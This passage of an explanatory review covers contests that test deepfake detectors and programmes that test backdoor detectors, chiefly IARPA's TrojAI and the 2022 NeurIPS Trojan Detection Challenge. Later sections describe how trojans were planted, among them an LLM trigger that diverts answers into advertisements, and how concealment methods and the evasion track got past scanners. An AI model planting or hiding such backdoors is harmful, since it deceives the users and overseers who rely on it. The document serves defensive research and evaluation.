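Sharing a picture often shrinks or compresses it, and a forger can add damage on purpose. A 2026 contest at NTIRE, a workshop on image restoration, tested whether detectors could still spot fakes in damaged pictures. Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* that they gave entrants only 1,000 training images, mainly to show the kinds of damage to expect, and let them add any public dataset. The test images had further kinds of damage, including salt-and-pepper noise, black-and-white filters and a faint, enlarged copy of the picture laid over the original. Some of the test fakes were also made with face-manipulation programs not used for the training images.

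The contest had 337 participants and 57 submissions on the final leaderboard. The organisers released the 1,000 public test images only 24 hours before the deadline and allowed each team one submission, to make it hard for entrants to label the images by hand and train on them. The organisers then ran the leading entries themselves on a hidden set of another 1,000 images that included one more forgery method and two more kinds of damage.

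All seven teams that took this second test scored lower on it than on the public images. AntInternational had led on the public images with an AUROC of 0.923, just ahead of ShallowReal on 0.922, but dropped to 0.869 and third place. ShallowReal won with 0.917. With 500 real and 500 fake images, the standard error of such a score is about 0.009, which is much larger than the 0.001 gap between the two teams on the public test and much smaller than their 0.048 gap on the hidden one. The seventh team fell furthest, from 0.842 to 0.762. Hopf and colleagues saw no major change in the ranking, so they did not suspect anyone of training on the public test set. The new damage and the new forgery method could explain the lower scores without any cheating.

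Most of the best entries combined several large networks that had learned general visual features from huge collections of pictures. ShallowReal used only one, trained at many image sizes. A team called Zeke submitted a published detector without further training and scored 0.824 on the public images. The best entrants improved on that baseline by about 0.10.

The SAFE challenge had a similar test for video. The organisers processed each of 162 videos in 14 ways, most of which a viewer would barely notice. On average, the top five teams had an AUROC of 0.88 on the untouched videos, but only 0.77 to 0.79 after ordinary re-compression. Playing a video on a screen and filming it with another camera lowered the average to 0.62. The organisers had expected refilming to make fakes look real, but it also made the detectors raise more false alarms on real videos.

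### Speech contests

Speech researchers encountered the problem of unfamiliar fakes early. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that detectors in the first ASVspoof contest, in 2015, were nearly perfect on familiar attacks but very poor on one unfamiliar speech synthesiser. In the 2017 contest, stretches of digital silence in some recordings made the task trivial.

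For the fifth contest in the series, the organisers cut the silence from both ends of the test recordings and let the forgers practise. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes how one group of volunteers built speech synthesisers, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the synthesised speech. A second group then cloned voices, tested them on the stand-ins and adjusted their methods to fool those detectors. The final test had about 680,000 recordings and 16 attacks, none of which appeared in the training data. Seven of the attacks also used filters designed to mislead a detector or a voice-recognition system. This process is closer to what a real forger might do, although the forgers practised only on the stand-ins, not on the contest entries.

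Speech contests have long measured accuracy mainly by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Two detectors that had done well in earlier years had rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry limited to the contest's training data reached 8.6%, and another team reached 2.6% in a separate ranking that allowed outside data and pre-trained networks.

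Wang and colleagues ranked the entries by a cost that reflects how someone might use them:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor of 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, since (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. The organisers calculated each entry's weighted error both at a threshold fixed in advance and at the entry's best possible threshold, which they could find only because they knew which recordings were fake. The entry with the 2.6% error rate had a weighted error of 0.075 at its best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one, where it would have accepted every fake.

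The fixed threshold was −ln 1.9, or about −0.64. It suits scores that are the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of the recording if it is genuine divided by its likelihood if it is fake. Several leading teams scaled their scores from 0 to 1 instead, so every recording was above the threshold. The rules encouraged the logarithmic scale but did not require it, and a team can convert its scores without changing their order. Still, anyone using these entries as submitted would have had to find a new threshold, which requires labelled recordings similar to those the detector will be used on.

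The 2026 contest described in *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave teams English recordings to practise on, then tested them on more than 100,000 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including Singaporean English and Taiwanese Mandarin. The final recordings also had heavier compression, sound effects and simulated gaps in streaming. The team that led in practice saw its error rate rise from 1.3% to 5.7% in the final test, and it lost first place to a team whose rate rose from 4.6% to 5.1%. Another team moved from tenth place to third as its error rate fell from 16.0% to 8.0%. The baseline had error rates of 37.7% in practice and 42.6% in the final test.

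A new generator doesn't always make a test harder. *Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest on fake background sounds, in which one track used a type of generator that was missing from the training data. Error rates on that track were generally lower than on the other, and the lowest was 0.25%, although the organisers had expected it to be the harder track.

Organisers can also let contestants make the new fakes. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that 40% of a detector's score in the 2026 ImageCLEF audio task depended on fakes made by other entrants.

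### The British government's challenge

The UK Home Office runs its Deepfake Detection Challenge with the science ministry, the Alan Turing Institute and a government innovation unit called the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE). For the first round, ACE created two million items of training data, according to the trade publication Identity Week's *ACE leads the Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Over 200 people from across government came to see the results in London in July 2024, according to ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024).

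The second round, in January 2026, combined benchmark tests with a live event based on realistic scenarios, according to CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, which had more than 350 participants, including INTERPOL and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, as reported in The Paypers' *UK government develops deepfake detection evaluation framework*. Teams had to separate real from fake media under time pressure, in cases about national security and public safety.

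This format can show officials whether a tool is quick and easy to use, which an AUROC doesn't measure. But the UK Government's case study, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, gives no error rates, so outsiders can't compare the tools or tell whether they had improved since 2024. The case study says the government is also building an evaluation framework to test detectors on impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images, and that the results will set standards for industry.

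According to the same case study, people shared around eight million deepfakes in 2025. Identity Week had published that number as a projection early in 2025, so it may not be a count.

### Deepfakes that people reported in 2024

Contest organisers usually have to make or commission fakes, but TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a free detection website, could collect them from its users. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered material that people had uploaded to the site or flagged on social media as possibly fake. After removing duplicates and pictures without realistic faces, they had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

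Seven people labelled the material. They looked for the original source, consulted fact-checkers and searched for signs of AI, such as lips out of sync with the voice. They discarded items they could not classify. When the researchers had a tenth of the items labelled again, the two labels differed in 7% to 9% of cases, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to label.

Chandra and colleagues then tested nine open-source detectors, three for each medium, and 22 commercial ones. They also retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest.

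| | Open-source AUROC on earlier test data | Open-source AUROC on reported media | Best commercial AUROC | Best commercial accuracy | Best open-source accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% | 75% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% | 86% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% | 69% |

The paper's headline figures are falls in AUROC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The audio and image figures match its table of scores, but the video scores in that table give an average fall of about 41%. The falls are also more severe than the percentages suggest, because guessing scores 0.5. A detector whose score falls by half from a perfect 1.0 can no longer tell real from fake.

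The commercial detectors did much better, though none reached 90% accuracy. Contracts required the researchers to keep the vendors anonymous, so readers cannot compare a particular product's score with its maker's claims. *VendorBench-100* (2026) describes the results as markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims in general. After retraining, the best open-source detectors came close to the commercial ones on video and audio, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' main advantage is their training data.

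Background music cut the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by 18 percentage points, mostly because they missed more fakes. Video detectors had trouble when only one of several faces was fake, or when the forger had altered an object or a place instead of a face. Most contest data since 2020 has consisted of single faces or single voices, so it would not have shown the two video weaknesses.

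### Newer tests

Results from the second half of 2026 are no better for specialised detectors. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), published in October, tested ten image detectors on forgeries of the kind that circulate online. Their AUROC scores were between 7 and 45 points lower than their averages on eight earlier benchmarks. General-purpose AI models that can read both text and images did better. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real and on fake images, was 73%, compared with 60% for forensic models and 58% for the ordinary image detectors. The best was a Gemini model with 79%.

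One likely reason is that a general-purpose model can check whether the pictured event is plausible, as well as look for traces of editing. This check can also mislead the model, as when a GPT model classified a fake picture of a fire as real because the light and terrain looked right. General-purpose models detected only about half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of real photographs.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (August 2026) reported tests of seven detectors on crisis videos from nine current generators. The researchers made the videos themselves, so the videos are not a sample of what circulates. When the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, they caught on average between 3% and 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator, while flagging 5% of all videos at random would catch 5% of the fakes.

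Trained people may still spot fakes better than publicly available tools do. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), professional investigators tested six such tools on images without knowing which were fake. The investigators' own judgments were better than those of any tool.

### What reported fakes can't show

The collection represents only deepfakes that somebody suspected and reported, although Chandra and colleagues call it representative of deepfakes in the wild. Users often turned to TrueMedia.org when they could not decide for themselves, so the collection probably has disproportionately many difficult cases, and detectors might do better on everything that circulates. But it also leaves out fakes so good that nobody questions them. These effects work in opposite directions, and the collection gives no way to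 tell which is larger.

It also covers some uses of deepfakes better than others. Many of the users were journalists and fact-checkers, and nearly 79% of the material was in English. A cloned voice used in a phone call to one victim, or a sexual image shared in a private chat, is unlikely to reach a public website.

The researchers' labelling and scoring probably made the detectors look more accurate than they were. They removed items that people could not classify, and when a detector failed to process a file, they left that file out of its score. When the labellers could not trace an audio recording to its source, they called it fake only if they could hear signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. The commercial audio detectors were therefore scored partly against labels they had helped to determine, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, and their 89% accuracy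 is less reliable than the figures for video and images.

Finally, the mix of real and fake items in the test doesn't show how common fakes are in ordinary traffic. One open-source detector called almost every image fake and was right 63% of the time, so about 63% of the images must have been fakes. The best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If only one image in 1,000 were fake, about 6% of the images this detector flagged would be fake.

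## TrojAI: the US government's repeated tests for hidden backdoors

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gave the same teams a new test every few months from 2020 to 2024, whereas most deepfake contests tested their entrants and then ended. Repeating the tests let the organisers change whatever had made the last round too easy. A detector had to estimate the probability that a trained AI model contained a trojan, or hidden backdoor, without access to the model's training data.

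### A funded programme with a leaderboard

IARPA presented its plan for TrojAI to possible bidders in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. It lists four lead contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. Several university groups worked with them. TrojAI had the format of a contest, but IARPA paid the teams it had chosen for their research and offered no cash prize for coming first.

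Outsiders could also submit detectors to the public leaderboard if they named a contact at an institution. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, admit that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did. The programme's managers, testers and contracted teams wrote the report, so it isn't an independent assessment, though it includes many results that are unfavourable to the detectors.

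The US standards agency NIST ran the tests with three other research organisations. They built 19,264 AI models for the rounds, about half with trojans. The first four rounds used classifiers of traffic signs. In the simplest trojan, a coloured polygon on one kind of sign made the classifier mistake that sign for another kind. Other triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, and some were filters over the whole image, like those in photo apps. IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to cover more kinds of AI and to study how to remove trojans. By then the rounds had moved on to text, and later ones included object detectors, malware detectors and simulated agents. One agent normally crossed a grid safely but walked into lava when the trigger appeared.

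Repeating the tests let the organisers fix a problem with the first round on large language models, in April 2024. They had planted fixed phrases, which the models learned so well that one, given the word "mercury", would always continue with "laboratory thermometer" and complete its own trigger. In later models, the organisers planted a change in behaviour instead. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, often one it had made up to suit the question.

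Teams had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in June 2020, but only 120 in a text round in August 2023 and 12 in the April 2024 round. The organisers wanted to see whether detectors could work with fewer examples, and large models were also much harder to produce in quantity.

### How NIST tested a detector

TrojAI used a sequestered evaluation, which worked as follows:

1. NIST published a set of training models, labelled clean or trojaned, and each team built its detector on them.
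2. The team packed the detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needed, and uploaded it.
3. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied the container to a virtual machine with its own graphics processor and no access to the internet or the local network.
4. The detector examined each test model and gave a probability that it had a trojan. NIST put the score on the leaderboard and sent the team its logs. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.
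5. NIST ran the better detectors on a separate set of holdout models, to check whether the teams had fitted their detectors to the test models.

The test models served as the public test set, and the holdout models served as the hidden test set. The isolated machine protected government computers from unknown code.

The detectors had to be fast as well. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average, because they had to search every combination of object, wrong label and position.

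The target was a log loss of about 0.345, half the 0.693 that a detector would get by always answering 0.5. A detector reaches it when the probabilities it gives to the correct labels have a geometric mean of about 71%.

Many early detectors told clean models from trojaned ones better than their log loss suggested, because they were overconfident. An entry in the August 2020 round had an AUROC of 0.71 but a log loss of 6.19. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. The organisers eventually made AUROC the main measure but still reported log loss.

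The change let teams concentrate on finding trojans, but it also hid a problem for users. Someone with a single model to check needs a yes or a no, and AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold. Two of the detectors with a perfect AUROC in the April 2024 round had log losses of 0.28 and 0.32, and the second would only just have met the old target.

### Searching the weights

The teams settled on two main approaches. One, weight analysis, examines the numbers a network has learned, without running the network. ICSI's detector calculated simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the largest, the smallest, the average and the spread. It also calculated singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learned from the labelled training models which combinations of these figures were typical of a trojan.

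Some trojans leave an easily understood sign in the network's weights. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one label, the network has to accept a much wider range of inputs for that label than for the others. A group at the University of California, San Diego, found that this often made the last-layer weights for the target label unusually large.

Weight analysis can be very quick. ICSI's detector checked all the models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, with an AUROC of 0.99. The method works best when all the models were adapted from the same published network, because their weights start out nearly identical and a trojan stands out. Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because they start from different random weights, and two that behave alike may have the same units in a different order. Sorting the weights before comparing them helps, but discards information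 about each weight's position.

Trojans are also hard to detect in large networks, which have more spare capacity for spreading a trojan thinly. ICSI found that its detector became less accurate as the models grew. A larger model also has more features to measure, so the detector needs more labelled examples to learn from.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trojan's trigger from the model's behaviour. For an image classifier, the detector picks a possible target label and adds a patch to some clean images. It then adjusts the patch step by step using the gradient, the direction that most increases the model's score for the target label. If a very small patch makes the model give many different images the same wrong label, the model probably has a trojan.

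Doing this for every label is slow. A group led by Purdue University developed K-Arm, which gives most of its time to labels whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

Text needs a different technique, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. PICCOLO, also from the Purdue group, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which can change gradually. Once the search finds likely words, PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Its AUROC was about 0.9 on 3,839 models, and it came first in two text rounds.

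For large language models, the group's BAIT detector searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word. BAIT tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as that first word and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. It had a perfect AUROC in the April 2024 round, and again, without adjustment, on a revised set of models.

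The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in several later rounds. The figures come from separate results tables, so small differences mean little.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
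| Agents in a fixed lava world, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a random lava world, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

The report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The clearest support in the table comes from the February 2023 round, which had more varied object detectors than the round before it. But the report uses the term loosely enough to include SRI's method for the lava agents, which measured how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its decisions and did not reconstruct a trigger. Weight analysis performed just as well in several rounds and needed far less computation.

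Trigger inversion does have the advantage of producing evidence, because testers can try a reconstructed trigger on the model, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor.

Neither column shows how well a detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it. The organisers sometimes chose trojans that existing detectors found difficult, as in the Android round, but they finished the models before the teams submitted their entries. Researchers in the programme built a more direct test called GRASP, which alters how a model's output changes around the trigger. It evaded gradient-based inversion methods, and the trojan still worked.

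### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

The testers checked separately whether detectors had been fitted too closely to particular models and whether they were too specialised for one round. To test specialisation, they ran each detector from image rounds 2, 3 and 4, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two rounds.

Most detectors did poorly on models from other rounds. The team from Arm and the University of California, San Diego, did well in round 3 but badly on the models from rounds 2 and 4. SRI's main team did well in round 4 but not on models from earlier rounds. The team that entered as Perspecta-PurdueRutgers improved, and some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models.

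Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, but the improvement was on models from earlier rounds. By round 4, the teams could already have trained on the published models from rounds 2 and 3. Users care more about how a detector handles the next kind of model, and those results were weak. No round 3 detector from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did well on round 4 models, and the other leading teams' detectors did little better.

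To study overfitting, the testers ran successive round 4 entries from several teams on the training, test and holdout models. Scores were often better on the training models than on the other two sets. Three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models and poorly on the others. The team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models, and it met the target. Test and holdout scores were similar, so the teams did not seem to have exploited the leaderboard by submitting repeatedly.

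That conclusion comes from one image round. The report also gives test and holdout scores for the first nine rounds, and the gap between them is larger in some later rounds. The table below shows the log loss of the detector that led on the test models, and of a combination of detectors the testers made afterwards. Round 3 is missing because the report gives no holdout score for the leading detector.

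| Round | Leading detector, test | Same detector, holdout | Combined detectors, test | Combined detectors, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.303 | 0.281 | 0.274 | 0.221 |
| 2, images | 0.324 | 0.389 | 0.267 | 0.716 |
| 4, images | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| 5, opinions in reviews | 0.252 | 0.241 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
| 6, opinions in reviews | 0.255 | 0.296 | 0.166 | 0.343 |
| 7, names in text | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.221 |
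| 8, answering questions | 0.307 | 0.436 | 0.253 | 0.483 |
| 9, mixed text tasks | 0.326 | 0.391 | 0.330 | 0.487 |

In round 8, the leading detector's log loss rose from 0.307 to 0.436 on the holdout models, well above the target. The team may have overfitted to the leaderboard, but the holdout models may also have been harder, since all four detectors with both scores in the report did worse on them, by between 0.06 and 0.13. The detector that comes first on a test has also usually had some luck. Still, the reassuring result from round 4 may not apply to the whole programme.

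### Combining the teams' detectors

The combined detector in the table is a weighted sum of the probabilities from the best entries. The weights were chosen with LASSO, a method that sets many of them to zero and so removes weak or redundant detectors. The testers seem to have fitted the weights to the results on the test models, so the combination's test scores overstate its performance and its holdout scores are a fairer comparison.

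On the holdout models, the combination beat every individual detector in five of the first nine rounds. In round 3, for example, it had a log loss of 0.171, while the best individual detector had 0.293. In the other four rounds, at least one individual detector did better than the combination. Its log loss of 0.716 in round 2 was worse than it would have been if it had answered with a probability of 0.5 for every model.

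Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes, as the top deepfake detectors of 2020 often did. The TrojAI detectors tended to agree with each other, with an average correlation between their answers of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Many were successive versions from the same team, and nearly identical entries add little to a combination.

Another study used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees, to compare combinations of detectors from one team with combinations across teams. The cross-team combinations did better, which the report presents as an argument for funding several approaches. But the testers still judged the best individual entries safer for someone who wanted one dependable detector than the LASSO combination or a similar one they had tried, because the individual entries' scores changed less on new models.

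### Trojans that nobody planted

A clean model can also behave as if it had a trojan. If most pictures of cows in its training data had grass in the background, it may use the grass to recognise cows. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, persistently caused false alarms.

The organisers tried to reduce the problem by training accurate models that were hard to fool with small changes to an image. The teams also built filters, such as Purdue's Ex-Ray, which takes a trigger that another detector has found between two classes and checks whether it just reproduces the normal differences between them.

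Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of internal units whose values can be swapped to turn one class into the other. It makes the same comparison between images with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets of units largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%.

The report is inconsistent about how fully this solved the problem. One passage says TrojAI overcame it with statistical techniques and tests using patches, but the chapter on future work lists natural weaknesses and false alarms as open questions.

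Such alarms also may not all be mistakes. An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier sabotaged a model needs to separate planted trojans from natural ones, but someone deciding whether the model is safe to use may want to reject it in either case. TrojAI's scoring suited the investigator, because it counted an alarm on a clean model as an error even if the weakness was real.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

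NIST had accepted trojaned models into the rounds only if their trojans worked reliably. But a trojan that works occasionally may be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly. Such a trojan might also leave fainter traces, so the testers checked the detectors on models that NIST had built but left out of the official tests.

The government's catalogue entry for many of these unused models, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, warns that they may be poorly trained. Some were merely surplus, while others fell short of the required accuracy or trojan success rate. The testers partly addressed this by choosing models that still did their normal task well.

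The testers began with an August 2023 round on models that answer questions about a text. Trojaned models in the official round had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the planted answer when the trigger was present. Most of the models with weaker trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The testers reran every detector submitted up to March 2024 and found that the weaker trojans made little difference to detection, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

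The results for large language models were very different. In the April 2024 round, each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers found 12 unused models whose triggers all fell short of that but whose general ability was still acceptable. On these models, they reran the best detector from each of the four teams that had reached a perfect AUROC in the official round. Some detectors did much worse, and the weakest did about as well as guessing.

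The exact scores are unreliable because so few models were tested. The official test also had only 12 models, so its perfect scores were not very strong evidence. But a fall from perfect to chance is too large to dismiss. Detectors such as BAIT look for text that a model has memorised very firmly, and the text of a less reliable trojan may be memorised less firmly. That is a plausible reason for the fall, but it is a guess, because the report doesn't identify the four detectors.

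### What the organisers concluded

A sensitivity study found that many detectors handled changes in a model's architecture or source data well but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as how long the model had trained, how accurate it was and what the trigger looked like. Methods also transferred poorly between kinds of AI. Teams could often reuse the general idea, but adapting an image detector to text took a lot of work.

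Removing a trojan proved no easier than finding one. The organisers scored removal as follows:

fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of the model's normal ability kept)

A perfect repair scores 1. In the round on removing backdoors from language models, the best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from late December 2024 or later scored 0.52, not far above the 0.45 of the example program NIST supplied. Reese and colleagues say that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

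They are even harsher about large language models, which they call "a security crisis", and they describe traditional detection methods as obsolete and requiring too much computation. The perfect scores of April 2024 came from a small test with fixed trigger phrases and fixed answers. Researchers have since planted trojans that react to a whole topic, such as computer science, so there is no particular phrase to find.

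The programme's measurements don't fully support the verdict. The largest models in TrojAI had about 9 billion parameters, and the report describes its work on language models as only introductory. The organisers did not test reasoning models, or agents built on language models, on a large enough scale to show whether detecting trojans in them is impossible. Their results show that a detector can get a perfect score on one set of planted phrases and fail when the same kind of trojan is slightly less reliable.

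## Prize contests to find planted trojans

An attacker who expects someone to scan a model will try to hide the trojan from the scanner, and TrojAI tested this only occasionally. In 2022, a group of researchers held a public contest on concealment, the Trojan Detection Challenge, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The contest website lists a $50,000 prize pool and names Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, as the sponsor. Mazeika and colleagues report that 193 teams joined and 70 submitted entries.

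### Near-perfect scores on hidden trojans

The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned. A third were for training detectors, a third for scoring during the contest and a third for the final test. The trigger was either a small patch of random pixels or a random pattern blended into the whole picture, and it made the network give one fixed label whatever the picture showed.

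To hide a trojan, the organisers started from a clean network and trained it further until it reacted to the trigger, penalising it for differing from other clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally when it saw a wrong trigger. The best existing detector, a trigger-inversion method called Neural Cleanse, had an AUROC of only 73.7% on these networks. The top three teams scored 99.98%, 99.96% and 99.5%.

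| Task | Measure | Best existing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the label it forces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap score | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans in the final round | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

The weak result is for locating the trigger. Teams had to mark where in the image the patch went and what shape it had, but did not have to reproduce its pixels. The score was:

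overlap = area shared by the predicted and true patches ÷ area covered by either patch

For two patches of the same size, a score of 28.4% would mean they shared about 44% of their area. The best entries nearly always detected a trojan and identified the label it forced, but they identified its trigger only roughly. This may be partly because fewer teams tried. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, count five teams in the track on labels and triggers and 18 in the detection track.

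### When contestants built the trojans

In the evasion track, teams acted as attackers, and each had to build 200 trojaned digit classifiers whose triggers worked more than 97% of the time. The contest server then ran three detectors on them. One was trained anew on each team's networks, and the other two were fixed tests of simple properties such as accuracy. A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three reached, and the lowest score won. Ordinary trojans scored 94.1% and the organisers' hidden ones 73.9%. The three best teams scored 49.3%, 52.6% and 54.2%.

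This scoring rule had a flaw. A detector with an AUROC of 20% ranks most trojaned networks as less suspicious than clean ones, so anyone who reverses its answers has a detector with an AUROC of 80%. A well-hidden trojan should hold every detector at 50%, where reversing the answers gains nothing. The rule rewarded teams for pushing the two fixed detectors below that. A better rule would have been:

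evasion score = the largest value, over all the detectors, of max(AUROC, 100% − AUROC)

Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning trojans still beat theirs after allowing for this, and that the trainable detector really did fall to chance level. But they published only the highest AUROC for each team, so nobody can recompute the ranking from the paper.

For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with trojans built by the method of the second-placed team, NJUST. They had planned to use the winner's method, and their paper doesn't explain the change. Against these trojans, Neural Cleanse scored 60.3% and two other established detectors scored about 50%. Two entrants scored 100%.

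Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades today's detectors may still be easy for a new detector to find. That is fair, but attackers had no chance to study the new detectors and respond, because the contest ended with the three-day final round.

### A mark of the trojan, or of how the organisers made it

The winning detectors were surprisingly simple. The Exness team, which won the detection track, trained a simple model on summary statistics of each layer's weights, much like ICSI's detector in TrojAI. This worked well on three of the four kinds of network in the contest. The team also used trigger inversion. The IUB team, which had one of the two perfect entries in the final round, treated the weights as one long sequence and used a classifier designed for time series.

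Mazeika and colleagues take this as good news for defenders, because it suggests that an attacker can't easily plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. An earlier paper, *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), reported 100% detection on commonly used datasets from the final layer alone.

Unlike the clean networks, the trojaned networks in the contest had been trained further by the organisers, with extra penalties. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising traces of that extra training, and would then be useless against an attacker who used a different method.

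The organisers knew that accidental clues were a risk, so their rules banned "loopholes", such as using the counter in some networks that records how many batches of data they processed in training. But the rules allowed anything that a team could derive from the trained weights, where subtler traces would be. They also barred teams from training more networks, so that teams with more computers would have no advantage. This was reasonable, but it meant that teams could learn only from trojans that the organisers had made.

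*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that takes a weighted sum of the weights that differ most between clean and trojaned networks. On the four kinds of network in the 2022 contest, it had an AUROC of between 0.87 and 1.00, provided that the weights in each layer were first sorted by size. The sorting was needed because these networks had started from different random weights.

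The detector scored perfectly on one kind of network even without sorting. Each trojan had its own trigger and a random target label, so a mark tied to a particular trojan should appear in different places in different networks. A perfect score from fixed positions suggests that the detector found something common to all the trojaned networks. The extra training could have caused that, or it might be an effect of carrying any trojan.

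Another of their experiments is evidence that detectors can find marks left by the trojan itself. They trained 400 small networks from scratch, some clean and some trojaned, so a detector could not identify the trojaned ones by an extra round of training. A detector trained on one of the two trigger types had an AUROC of 0.83 to 1.00 on the other. However, all 400 networks came from the same group, and the method failed when the test differed more from the training data. In TrojAI's February 2023 round, where both the models and the triggers had changed, it scored 0.52, about the same as guessing.

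Huster and colleagues also show that no one understands these clues well. In another TrojAI round, the average size of a network's weights didn't separate trojaned networks from clean ones at all, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time.

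A sham trojan would be the clearest test of whether a detector recognises trojans or only the training procedure used to plant them. The organisers would put clean networks through the same extra training, with the same penalties and number of steps, but pair the trigger with correct labels so that no trojan formed. A detector that flagged these networks would be recognising the procedure, while one that cleared them and still caught the real trojans would be detecting some property of the trojans themselves.

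Organisers could also run the winning detectors, without retraining them, on trojans that other people made with their own methods. Several teams had produced such networks in the evasion track, but Mazeika and colleagues report no test of this kind. TrojAI's results give some reason to doubt that the detectors would do well, since most TrojAI detectors did badly on models from other rounds.

How an attacker plants the trojan probably matters too. A LessWrong post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that simple methods often damage a language model so much that nobody would deploy it, for instance by making it easier to jailbreak in ordinary ways. A detector that succeeds on such models may only be finding crudely planted trojans. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a bounty announced on the Hugging Face forum, claims that its backdoor has no learned statistical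 signature. It reports that every published scanner that runs on a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious. The organisers chose the scanners and ran the tests themselves, so someone else needs to confirm the results.

### The 2023 contest on language models

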